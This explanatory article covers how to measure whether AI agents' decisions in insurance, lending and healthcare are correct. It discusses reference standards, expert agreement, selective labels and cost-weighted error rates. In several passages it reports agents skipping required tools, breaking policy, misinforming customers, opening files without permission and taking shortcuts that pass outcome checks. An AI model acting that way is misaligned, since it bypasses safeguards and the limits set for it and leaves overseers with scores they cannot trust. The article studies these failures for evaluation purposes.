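# Measuring whether AI agents' decisions are correct in regulated sectors

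## What a correct decision is, and why uptime and speed cannot show it

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to work through several steps, use tools such as databases and payment systems, and make or carry out decisions. Banks, insurers and health authorities have begun to give agents work that trained staff used to do, such as checking a claim against a policy, renewing a prescription or placing a trade. In these fields, the law or a regulator sets who may decide, on what grounds, and how the person affected can contest the result. An agent may work quickly, cheaply and without software faults while many of its decisions are wrong, and the monitoring tools engineers use to keep a service running will not detect those wrong decisions.

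Anyone checking whether an agent's decision was correct usually starts from the trace, the record of what the agent read, wrote, said and did on one case. Software engineers used the word before there were agents. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, an introduction from an open-source project for monitoring software, defines a trace as the path of a single request through an application's services. An agent's trace also includes the text the model produced, often with its stated reasoning. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world once the agent has finished. For example, a flight-booking agent may end by writing that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

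### An invented insurer

Many American health plans require prior authorisation, which means a doctor must get the insurer's approval before a treatment or the insurer will not pay. KFF, a health policy research organisation, gathered the figures that large insurers had to publish for 2025 in *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). KFF found that private insurers in Medicare Advantage, a branch of the federal programme for older and disabled people, denied 12% of standard requests.

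Suppose, as an invented example, that an insurer has an agent decide 10,000 of these requests a month, of which 9,000 meet the coverage rules and 1,000 do not. The agent denies 1,200, the same share as in KFF's figures, but 400 of those denials are wrong because the patients were entitled to cover. It also approves 200 requests that the rules exclude.

| | Request meets the rules | Request does not meet the rules | Total |
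|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approves | 8,600 | 200 | 8,800 |
| Agent denies | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The insurer already has the figures in the right-hand column, because its own software counts approvals and denials. Filling in the two middle columns requires a reference standard, which is an answer treated as right when scoring a decision, together with the method that produced it. The example assumes a reference standard, but in practice one is hard to get.

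### What uptime, latency and error rates measure

Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter from its handbook for reliability engineers, defines the numbers that people who run online services usually watch. Availability, or uptime, is the share of time that a service is usable, and engineers often compute it as the share of well-formed requests that succeed. The chapter gives 99.95% as the target for Google's rented virtual machines, which allows about 22 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Latency is the time a service takes to respond. Engineers track the slowest requests as well as the average, because a typical request may take 50 milliseconds while one in twenty takes a second. The error rate is the share of requests that fail.

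None of these calculations uses the content of a decision. If the insurer replaced its agent with a single line of code that answered "approved" to every request without opening it, the code would run whenever the machine was up, respond in milliseconds, and have almost nothing that could crash. It would score perfectly on all three measures while approving all 1,000 requests that the rules exclude. If it answered "denied" instead, its scores would still be perfect, but 9,000 patients a month would lose cover they are owed. An agent that reads forty pages of medical records and consults two databases would score worse because it is slower and has more connections that can fail.

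In principle, an error rate includes wrong decisions, but in practice it can do so only if someone has first worked out how to recognise them. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, another chapter of the handbook, counts as a failure any response that carries the code for success but the wrong content. It adds that only end-to-end tests can detect such failures. In a test of this kind, an engineer submits a request whose right answer is already known and compares the response with that answer. This is easy when the right answer is obvious. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a shop whose website is up 100% of the time but does not always put the black shoes in the basket when a customer clicks on them, and anyone can see which shoes are in a basket. Whether a patient qualifies for spinal surgery under a particular policy is harder to establish.

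Google tells its engineers that correctness matters for every system but is usually not their responsibility, because it often depends on the data rather than the infrastructure. That is sensible at a company where other teams look after the data. An insurer that buys an agent and puts its IT department in charge of it may find that no one is responsible for whether the agent's decisions are correct.

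Making an agent faster can also make its work worse. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of Claude Code, its programming agent, because some users were waiting so long that the screen seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, the lower setting had greatly reduced latency and given slightly worse results. Users soon reported that the agent felt less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* also describes a second change meant to reduce waiting, which had a bug that discarded the agent's earlier reasoning at every turn. The agent kept working, with less and less record of why it was doing what it did. Human reviewers and several layers of automated tests missed the bug, and the company's evaluations did not at first reproduce the complaints.

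Something similar had happened in August 2025, when a routing fault sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that the fault affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Those users still got answers, but worse ones. Neither incident involved a regulated decision, and in both, users who could see that the output was bad raised the alarm. A patient who receives a denial letter is less able to spot an error, since few people know their insurer's coverage rules.

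*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports a case in which the slowest model had the highest success rate, though slowness does not prove that an agent is careful. Three models from 2025 were tested on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. OpenAI's GPT-5 took four to five times as long per task as the other two, but it succeeded most often by the benchmark's own scoring, on 79% of the shop's tasks and 60% of the airline's.

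Managers favour the automation rate, the share of cases that go through without a person. Maik Taro Wehmeyer, whose company Taktile sells software for financial decisions, told Newsweek that this rate can rise while the system approves bad loans or pays claims it should not (Mills, 2026, *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?*). Wehmeyer has a commercial interest in saying so, but the one-line agent supports his point because its automation rate is 100%.

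### Outcome, procedure and reasoning

A decision can be correct in three ways. Outcome correctness means the final decision matches the reference standard. Procedural correctness means the agent followed the rules, checks and permissions that govern how it decides. Reasoning validity means the agent's stated steps accurately reflect the evidence and support the conclusion. These often occur together, but none guarantees the others. Whether the stated steps actually produced the decision is a separate question, called faithfulness.

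An agent can reach the right outcome through a faulty procedure. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined traces from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, that had earned a perfect score for outcome. It found that agents had sometimes skipped a calculator their instructions required them to use and done the arithmetic themselves. One agent correctly added $248 and $259 to get $507. No one lost money, but the agent had bypassed the only safeguard against a wrong total. Breaches can be more serious than this, and they may be common. Cao and colleagues found violations behind 27% to 78% of the successes that τ-bench had reported, depending on the model and the domain. In some cases, agents broke the airline's or shop's policy or misinformed the customer. Another AI model did most of the scoring, though the researchers also reviewed 131 cases by hand.

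An agent can also be right by luck. In *TRUST*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) construct a case around a points score that doctors use to decide whether a patient with an irregular heartbeat needs blood thinners. The patient is a 58-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes, and his correct score is 2. Two traces reach that score, but only one applies each rule to the right evidence. The other confuses the patient's age with his weight and a blood value called creatinine, skips the rule for ages 65 to 74, infers high blood pressure from his raised creatinine although the clinical note states it, and merges two separate rules. These mistakes do not change his score, but if his creatinine were normal, the same reasoning would miss his high blood pressure and produce a score one point too low. In the invented example, 9,400 of the 10,000 decisions are correct, but the table does not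 show how many of those are correct by luck.

An agent can also follow the correct procedure and reach the wrong outcome. Suppose the insurer's rules require six weeks of physiotherapy before a scan. The agent opens every document it should and runs every check, but it reads "six sessions" in the notes as six weeks and approves the scan. Its reasoning and the outcome are both wrong. Or suppose the patient did complete the six weeks, but the clinic forgot to attach the record. The agent asks for the record as the rules prescribe, gets no reply and denies the request. Its procedure and reasoning are correct, but a patient who met the rules goes without the scan. This probably happens often with human reviewers too. KFF names missing documentation as one possible reason insurers reverse so many denials on appeal.

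An agent might reach the right answer through valid reasoning and still commit a breach, because it relied on a psychiatric file that it had no permission to open.

Sometimes the reference standard causes the mismatch. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a τ²-bench task and served the customer better than the test's designers had foreseen. The test marked this as a failure. An outcome score is only as reliable as the reference answer, and here the right answer is debatable because an airline might not welcome such a solution.

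A single pass or fail per case therefore leaves out much of what an overseer needs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), which draws on a close reading of hundreds of agent logs, makes the same criticism. Agents take shortcuts that happen to give correct answers, and they can reach a correct answer while causing harm that the answer does not show.

### Sound decisions with bad results

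Whether a decision was correct is also a separate question from how it turned out. A lender that grants a loan to an applicant with a steady job and a clean record has made a sound decision, even if the applicant then falls ill and defaults. If another lender approves a loan without checking the applicant's income, that is a bad decision even if the applicant repays every instalment. Approving an operation was not a mistake just because the operation failed, and denying a patient treatment that the rules entitled them to was wrong even if the patient recovered without it.

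Whether a decision was sound depends on the evidence available when it was made. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states that the whole industry must make it possible for someone other than the decision-maker to trace a decision back to that evidence. In the paper's fictional example, a trading agent buys shares because of an altered headline, and a loss eventually prompts a review. The loss does little to show whether the decision was sound. The headline did not appear in the feed it supposedly came from, so checking the feed would have exposed it. If the firm's procedure required that check, the agent decided badly, even if the purchase looked reasonable from the headline alone. The available evidence must include what the required checks would have found, because otherwise an agent could make any decision count as sound by skipping them.

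Good results can be just as misleading. Developers commonly test trading agents on past market data, but a model may have learned during training how those markets turned out. *Profit Mirage*, a study cited by Ren and colleagues, found that agents' Sharpe ratios, a measure of return for the risk taken, fell by 51% to 62% when the agents were tested on data from after their training data ended. Much of their apparent skill seems to have come from remembering past market outcomes.

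Results are still useful evidence when there are many of them. If a lender's borrowers default at twice the rate it predicted, and the economy has not worsened, something is wrong with the way the lender decides. But results are a poor guide to individual cases, which are what people dispute in regulated sectors. A single default, for example, is almost no evidence about the lender's judgement.

### What regulated sectors add

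When an agent denies cover, the patient has to pay, wait, contest the decision or go without. Because such decisions bind people, the law attaches duties to them. Since January 2026, most of the American health plans under federal prior-authorisation rules have had seven days to answer a standard request and 72 hours to answer an urgent one. They must also give specific reasons for a denial, according to Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*, a vendor's summary of the rules. Patients and their doctors can appeal, and when a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. A bank or insurer that buys its agent from another company remains responsible for the final decision, as Mills reports from the interview with Wehmeyer.

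Under these duties, procedure and reasoning matter in their own right. The invented insurer resembles WISeR, a federal pilot that began in six American states in January 2026. In WISeR, technology companies review requests for more than a dozen procedures under traditional Medicare, and the government has invited them to use AI. Hanson notes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that a human clinician must review every denial. A denial that the coverage rules fully support therefore still breaks the programme's rules if no clinician has reviewed it. The stated reasons matter too, because a patient can only argue against the grounds in the denial letter. If those grounds are wrong, the appeal will address the wrong issue, even if the denial itself was right.

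The companies in WISeR can earn a share of the savings when a request does not end in a paid claim, which is a reason to watch their denials closely. Within three months of WISeR's start, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs it, had written to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned. Any service report would show a backlog, but nobody can question a pattern of denials without a view of which requests deserved approval.

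The figures that insurers must publish do little to show whether their decisions were correct. Under CMS's official template, *Prior Authorization Metrics Reporting*, insurers report the percentages of requests approved, denied, approved after an appeal, and approved after a deadline extension, along with the mean and median response times. The one-line agent that approves everything would score very well on these measures. The invented insurer would report its 1,200 denials, but the 400 wrong ones would show up only where patients appealed and won, and few patients appeal. KFF found that Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials, but it could not tell from the published data whether the original decisions had been wrong or the original paperwork incomplete.

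## Establishing the right answer when experts disagree or outcomes are hidden

The table for the invented insurer was based on the assumption that 9,000 of the 10,000 requests met the coverage rules. A real insurer would have to find out how many did. It can apply a rule that determines the answer, wait for the outcome, or ask experts. Most reference standards in regulated work combine these sources because none of them can settle every case.

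### What a rule can settle

A rule gives the firmest answer when its terms need no interpretation. For example, a program can check whether a claim arrived before the deadline and get the same result every time. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) puts dose arithmetic and the final state of a record in this class. Checking whether a doctor's note captured what mattered in a visit falls outside it, because someone has to read the evidence and judge.

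Coverage rules often take more judgment to apply than their wording suggests. For example, it is unclear whether a patient has met a requirement for "six weeks of physiotherapy" if they attended for five weeks, stopped because of the pain and continued with exercises at home. Rules are also applied to the facts on file, so even a correctly applied rule can give the wrong answer if the clinic forgot to attach a record.

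In medicine, an answer can follow the written guidance and still be wrong for the patient, even when the facts are complete, because a guideline only summarises good practice. An insurance policy, by contrast, defines what the patient is owed. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 consultations at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya whose staff could ask an AI tool for advice. The physicians judged that 99% of the tool's responses fully or mostly matched local guidelines, yet they found potentially harmful advice in 7.8%, most often an unsuitable medicine or a serious diagnosis left out.

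### How far experts agree

Suppose two reviewers at the invented insurer read the same 1,000 requests without seeing each other's answers. Each approves 900, and their answers match on 910.

| | Reviewer B approves | Reviewer B denies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A approves | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Reviewer A denies | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Agreement of 91% sounds high, but two people who approved 90% of requests at random would also agree most of the time. Both would approve in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both would deny in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes 82%. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

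κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

Kappa is 1 when two reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Here it is 0.5. In the table, reviewer B would approve 45 of the 100 patient requests that reviewer A would deny.

Kappa also depends on how common the rarer answer is. In an example constructed by Abou Mrad and colleagues, clinicians and an automated judge (a model that grades another model's work) each label 100 medical notes as safe or unsafe. They agree on 90, and the judge misses five unsafe notes and raises five false alarms. If 50 notes are unsafe, the judge catches 45 and kappa is 0.8. If only five are unsafe, it catches none and kappa is just below zero. Neither percentage agreement nor kappa shows which errors the judge made, which is a good reason to publish the whole table.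 Kappa also doesn't show whether the labels are correct, since two reviewers who misread the policy in the same way have a kappa of 1.

Managers tend to overestimate how much their experts agree. In 2015 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave a series of cases to 48 underwriters, who price policies, at a large insurer, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem noise*. The firm's executives had told him they expected two randomly chosen underwriters to differ by about 10%, he recalls in Contagious' *Expert Perspectives*. The median difference was 55%. Claims adjusters setting payouts on identical claims differed by 43%, according to Kahneman's later book with two colleagues, cited in strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*.

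*Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) explains how to run a noise audit, which measures how much professionals differ when they judge the same cases, with examples from two financial services firms. Managers wrote several realistic case files, and about 70 professionals at one firm and 50 at the other spent half a day putting a dollar figure on two to four of them. Each firm did this on a single day so that word could not spread, and nobody told the staff that the exercise was about consistency. For every pair of employees, the researchers divided the difference between their two figures by the average of the two, so $600 and $1,000 give 400/800, or 50%. Executives had predicted differences of 5% to 10%, but the averages were 48% at one firm and 60% at the other. Staff with five or more years in the job differed about as much as everyone else.

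A noise audit measures how much answers to the same case vary, so it needs no reference standard. If reviewers set different prices for the same case, they cannot all be right, even if nobody knows the correct price. But the audit cannot catch a mistake that everyone makes, and an agent that set the same wrong price every time would show no noise. An insurer would still benefit from running one on its human reviewers before scoring an agent against them, because the result shows how unreliable a single reviewer's answer may be.

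### Turning several opinions into one answer

When reviewers disagree, the evaluator needs a rule for choosing one answer, and the agent's score depends on that rule. Suppose the insurer's agent decides the same 1,000 requests. On the 910 where the two reviewers agree, the agent matches them 865 times and contradicts them 45 times. On the 90 where they disagree, it sides with each reviewer half the time, and a third reviewer with the deciding vote would also agree with it half the time.

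| Rule for the 90 split cases | Agent's score |
|---|---|
| The agent must match both reviewers | 86.5% |
| A third reviewer gives the majority | 91.0% |
| The evaluator leaves split cases out | 95.1% |
| Matching either reviewer suffices | 95.5% |

The agent's decisions are the same in every row. When the only possible answers are yes and no, a rule that accepts either reviewer's answer will mark any decision on a split case correct, even a coin toss. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images*, three retina specialists decided whether patients' eye photographs showed enough diabetic damage for a referral, and they split two to one on 26 patients. The automated system IDx-DR matched the majority on 12 of these patients and the dissenter on 14. A majority rule counts 14 errors, and a rule that accepts any specialist's answer counts none.

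In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026), two clinicians graded the same 50 AI answers to medical questions. One passed 52% of them and the other passed 70%. The overall pass rate is therefore at most 52% if an answer needs both clinicians' approval, and at least 70% if it needs only one.

Researchers vary widely in how many experts they use to label test data and how they settle disagreements. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 167 datasets used to test AI on images of the eye. One grader labelled 29 of them, two graders labelled 43, and three or more labelled 41. The other 54 came with no information on the number of graders. Some teams settled disagreements by vote, some by discussion and some by asking a senior clinician.

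Discussion can find cases that a majority vote misses. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, asked three retina specialists to grade photographs alone and then to discuss each one they disagreed on until they reached consensus. Measured against the consensus grades, each specialist alone had caught between 74% and 82% of the moderate or worse cases, and a majority vote would have caught 88.1%.

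The rule also affected what the team could learn about its own model. When the team used the grades reached through discussion, sharper images raised the model's score for detecting mild or worse disease from 0.952 to 0.984, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When it used the majority vote instead, the gain was only about 1%. These comparisons treat the panel's final grade as the truth, so by themselves they show only that discussion changes the grades. A better reason to think discussion improved them is that it helped the specialists recognize, for example, that some apparent signs of disease were specks of dust on a lens.

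Discussion is less useful when experts disagree for reasons other than a missed detail. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) describes experts who rated an AI's replies on mental health. On boundaries, one expert scored 92% of the replies 2, while another spread the ratings across 3, 4 and 5. They understood the scale equally well but held different views of what an AI must disclaim. One of them remarked, "There's no blood test for a good response." If such a panel talks until it agrees, at least one expert has to give up a defensible professional view, and nobody can tell from the final label that anyone held it.

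Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest deciding beforehand which criteria are matters of fact and which are matters of judgment. Whether a note kept the instruction to seek emergency care is a matter of fact, so a disagreement about it is an error to resolve. Clinicians can reasonably differ on whether the note is complete enough, so the evaluator should keep the range of opinions and report where the AI falls within it. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) proposes measures of this kind, which compare a diagnosis with the range of expert opinion. Such a test is easier to pass when the experts are worse, because their opinions vary more and the AI is more likely to fall within the range. A range is also not enough for an insurer, which has to send the patient a single answer.

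Some teams give certain votes more weight. In *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026), two senior stroke physicians had 0.7 of a vote each and four medical students had between 0.1 and 0.4 each. When the two physicians agree, they outvote the students by 1.4 to 0.8, but when they differ, the students' votes decide. Other teams have a model choose the answer. *AcuityBench* (2026) tested this with GPT-5.4 on cases where physicians had disagreed about how urgently a patient needed care. In 165 of these cases, one answer had the most physician votes, and the model, which had seen the physicians' ratings, chose a different answer in 77. There may have been good reasons for those choices, but teams that use a model this way should not report its answers as the physicians' judgment.

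### Independent review of real visits in Kenya

One of the largest attempts to have outside experts judge real decisions also took place at Penda Health's clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. A newer version of Penda's tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, read the record while the clinician typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal. The tool only advised clinicians, but the same method of expert review would work equally well for an agent. Penda randomly chose half the clinicians in each clinic to have the tool.

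The researchers then drew a random sample of 5,666 visits and gave the records to 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya. The physicians did not know which clinicians had the tool, or that the study was about AI. They scored history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. In the main period of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

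Two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the visits, and they agreed poorly on whether there had been an error. Kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29, well below the invented reviewers' 0.5, although the raters had received training, worked examples and regular office hours for questions. The comparison between the two groups is more reliable than any single rating, because the raters could not tell the groups apart and their inconsistency therefore affected both alike. The sample was also random, so it represented ordinary visits as well as those that led to complaints. The absolute error rates are less reliable. The published effects imply that raters saw a treatment error in more than half the visits without the tool, and a more lenient panel might have reported a much lower figure.

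The raters also judged care from clinicians' notes, so part of the improvement may reflect fuller record-keeping. The tool prompted clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their typical note was 600 characters long, against 490 in the other group. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the tool's group said they were no better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Only about 40% of patients answered, and their behaviour was a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who had received unsuitable medicines were less likely to seek treatment elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the drugs they wanted. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

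A later randomised trial of the tool, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), followed 9,691 patients for 14 days to measure their outcomes. Physicians again rated treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool, but treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had it and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which is consistent with a worthwhile benefit or none. The trial could reliably detect only a halving of failures. Measuring outcomes also still required expert judgement. Two physicians decided whether each reported event counted as a treatment failure, and a third stepped in if they could not agree after discussion.

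### Outcomes that nobody sees

Observed outcomes work best when they are known for every case. Abou Mrad and colleagues note that American surgeons have a risk calculator built on 1.4 million operations at 393 hospitals. The records show which of those patients died or had complications, so anyone can compare the calculator's predictions with what happened. But the records leave out the patients whom surgeons declined to operate on.

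A bank learns whether the people it lends to repay, but almost never what happened to the people it refused. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. Bail is the standard example. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a defendant who makes bail may come to court, fail to appear or commit another crime. A defendant who stays in jail because they cannot pay has no chance to do any of these, so nobody can check whether the judge's fear was justified. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists the same problem in medical testing, child welfare, hiring and financial auditing. Denied scans also have this problem, since nobody sees what they would have shown.

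Suppose a lender's agent grants 800 of 1,000 applications and 40 of the borrowers default, a rate of 5%. Anywhere from none to all of the 200 people it refused might have defaulted, so the rate for all 1,000 applicants could have been as low as 4% or as high as 24%. Statisticians call such limits bounds. They require no assumptions about the missing cases, but here they are too wide to show whether the agent refuses the right people.

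Estimates of how refused applicants would have repaid may be wrong if they are based on approved borrowers with similar records. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that facts missing from the data may have influenced both the decision and the outcome. For example, a loan officer may have refused one of two applicants with identical records because of an evasive phone call. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains an exact answer only under two assumptions. Among cases with the same record, the choice of whom to approve must be unrelated to how the case would turn out, and every kind of case must have some chance of approval.

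An AI agent's trace helps satisfy the first assumption because it can show everything the agent read, including things a human would never have written down. But an agent may be less likely than humans to satisfy the second. If it applies the same cut-off every time, it refuses every applicant of a certain kind, leaving no similar borrowers whose repayment could be observed.

The most direct remedy is to approve a random sample of the cases the agent would refuse. If the lender grants loans to 50 of 200 such applicants and 15 default, the estimated default rate in that group is 30%, six times the rate among approved applicants. The sample is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 44%, but that is enough to show that the agent is refusing riskier applicants. The lender loses money on the loans that default. An insurer could likewise approve a random sample of the requests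 its agent wants to deny, but it could hardly justify denying valid requests at random to see what happens to the patients.

Where experiments are impossible, differences between decision-makers can partly replace them. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes how researchers did this with bail cases, which courts assign almost at random to judges who vary in leniency. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. An algorithm picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, and researchers compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 commit crimes, it has chosen better at the same rate of release. Using this method, called contraction, researchers showed that algorithms could beat some judges. The method cannot be used to assess decisions about defendants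 whom even the most lenient judge would jail. It also needs several decision-makers, so a firm that replaces all its reviewers with one agent loses the variation it depends on.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, suggest inferring hidden outcomes in cases where experts decide consistently. If nearly all experienced staff would refuse an applicant, the evaluator assumes that the loan would have failed. This is reasonable when the staff have good grounds, but if they share a prejudice, the reference standard will include that prejudice.

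Outcomes can also arrive too late to be useful. Kahneman and colleagues note that loan officers often wait several years to see how their loans turn out. Until then, the newest loans look better than they are, because few borrowers default in the first months. An evaluator should compare loans of the same age or use an early sign such as missed payments, though early signs introduce their own errors. By the time outcomes are known, the firm may have replaced the model that made the decisions. Even the Penda trial of GPT-4o, which had only 14 days of follow-up, finished in July 2025 but did not appear until June 2026, when the model was well behind the newest ones.

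### Agreement with experts as a pass mark

Since experts disagree and outcomes are slow to appear, a natural compromise is to call an agent good enough once it agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, state officials told the medical licensing board that clinicians agree with a prescription-renewal agent "as often as they agree with each other". This standard has some merit because regulators already accept the judgement of individual professionals who disagree with one another, and it seems unfair to ask an agent for a consistency that no group of doctors has shown.

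The invented insurer's agent passes this test because it agrees with each reviewer on 910 of the 1,000 requests, exactly as often as the reviewers agree with each other. Yet it contradicts both of them on 45 requests, which would be 450 a month at the insurer's full volume. A third human reviewer with the same agreement rates would also contradict both on 45, so the agent is no worse by that count. But the human's 45 may be unrelated mistakes, while the agent's could all come from one misreading that affects every patient with the same condition. The agreement rate would be the same in both cases, and so would kappa if the mix of approvals and denials were the same.

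Testing whether a model agrees with experts as much as they agree with each other sets a low bar when the experts often disagree. In the Penda study, OpenAI's models GPT-4.1 and o3 rated the same records as the physicians. On errors in history-taking, kappa between the models and the physicians was 0.28 and 0.31, compared with 0.26 between two physicians, so the models passed this test. They were still not interchangeable with the physicians. By GPT-4.1's ratings, the tool reduced treatment errors by 21.5%, compared with 12.7% by the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that the models may have overrated notes that clinicians had already improved with another model's advice.

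Shared mistakes are a more serious objection because comparing answers doesn't reveal them. If the reviewers and the agent all read "six sessions" of physiotherapy as six weeks, their answers will match and the agent will be marked correct. Common ways of building a reference standard make this worse. The stroke researchers who weighted their votes had experts look only at cases where the AI and ordinary staff disagreed. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* treated a grade as correct if the algorithm and the human grader agreed on it and nobody had reviewed the image further, so any mistake they shared on those images counted as correct for both. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that reviewers who have not seen the AI's verdict also check a random sample of the agreements. Blinding matters because, in a mammography study they cite, wrong suggestions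 from an AI roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

Reviewers who see only what the agent saw cannot correct for missing information. Three of the safety incidents that Penda recorded during its study involved too little history or documentation, and neither the tool nor a physician reading the file later could have supplied the missing detail. Experts can notice such gaps, but they differ in how strict they are about them. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the patient's last message from 50 medical conversations and tested whether four AI models recognised that something was missing. The clinicians' pass rates of 52% and 70% come from this test. Four automated judges passed between 66% and 84% of the same answers, so a judge could look typical compared with one clinician and lax compared with the other. The test was imperfect because 14 of the 33 distinct prompts behind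 those answers could still be answered after the deletion. The remedy for the insurer is to give some reviewers more information than the agent had. If a reviewer phones the clinic and learns that the patient did complete the physiotherapy, the denial was wrong on the facts, no matter how many people agreed with it after reading the file.

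## Scoring decisions by error, cost, escalation and consistency

Once the insurer has reference answers, it can score the agent's decisions against them. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of decisions that match. The invented agent decided 9,400 of 10,000 requests correctly, so its accuracy is 94%. But 9,000 of the 10,000 requests met the coverage rules, so the one-line program that approves everything would score 90%, four percentage points below the agent that reads the medical records.

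### Rates for each kind of error

The hypothetical insurer's table, which compares decisions with the correct answers, is what statisticians call a confusion matrix. An overseer can use it to calculate four rates that are more informative than accuracy.

| Measure | What it gives | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of valid requests that the agent approves | 8,600 / 9,000 | 95.6% |
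| Specificity | Share of invalid requests that it denies | 800 / 1,000 | 80.0% |
| Predictive value of an approval | Share of approvals that are right | 8,600 / 8,800 | 97.7% |
| Predictive value of a denial | Share of denials that are right | 800 / 1,200 | 66.7% |

The names come from medical testing, where sensitivity is the share of sick patients that a test detects. Here the target is valid requests. An auditor who was detecting invalid requests would swap the first two names, so auditors should state which kind of request they are detecting.

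Across 400 patients, the agent wrongly denies only 4.4% of those entitled to cover, but a third of its denials are wrong. Doctors need the second figure to decide whether to appeal a denial, but an insurer that wants to look good will quote the first.

Predictive values also depend on the share of requests that meet the rules. If the insurer moved its agent to a type of treatment for which only 7,000 of 10,000 requests were valid, and the agent's error rates on valid and invalid requests stayed the same, it would wrongly deny 311 patients and rightly deny 2,400. About 11% of its denials would then be wrong, down from 33%. A vendor can therefore report a smaller share of wrong denials by testing its agent on a pool with more invalid requests, even if the agent is no better.

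### Weighing errors by cost

Accuracy gives equal weight to wrong denials and wrong approvals. Suppose the insurer is also considering a more lenient agent, B, which wrongly denies 150 requests and wrongly approves 550. B makes 700 errors, compared with 600 for the current agent, A. The last three columns below give the total cost of each agent's errors, counting a wrong approval as 1 and a wrong denial as 1, 2 or 5.

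| | Wrong denials | Wrong approvals | Accuracy | Denial costs 1 | Denial costs 2 | Denial costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 400 | 200 | 94% | 600 | 1,000 | 2,200 |
| Agent B | 150 | 550 | 93% | 700 | 850 | 1,300 |
| Approve everything | 0 | 1,000 | 90% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Agent A is best when a wrong denial costs the same as a wrong approval, but agent B is better than A once a wrong denial costs more than 1.4 times as much. If it costs more than three times as much, the insurer would do better to approve every request than to use either agent.

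If a denial has probability q of being wrong, and a wrong denial costs w times as much as a wrong approval, denying has an expected cost of q × w and approving has an expected cost of 1 − q. Denying therefore has the lower expected cost only when q is below 1/(1 + w). At w = 5 that limit is about 17%. A third of agent A's 1,200 denials are wrong, so approving all of those cases would have a lower expected cost than denying them all. Some of the denials may still fall below the limit, and the agent could keep those if it can identify them.

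Choosing w means deciding how much harm to patients counts relative to costs to the insurer. The insurer pays for wrong approvals, while patients bear most of the harm from wrong denials, so an insurer that considered only its own costs might set w below 1, counting a wrong denial as less serious than a wrong approval. It makes sense to fix the weight before anyone knows which agent it favours, and to publish both error counts so that others can apply their own weights.

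### Weighing errors by severity

Wrong denials differ from one another too. Refusing a repeat scan of a sore knee and refusing chemotherapy each add one to the count.

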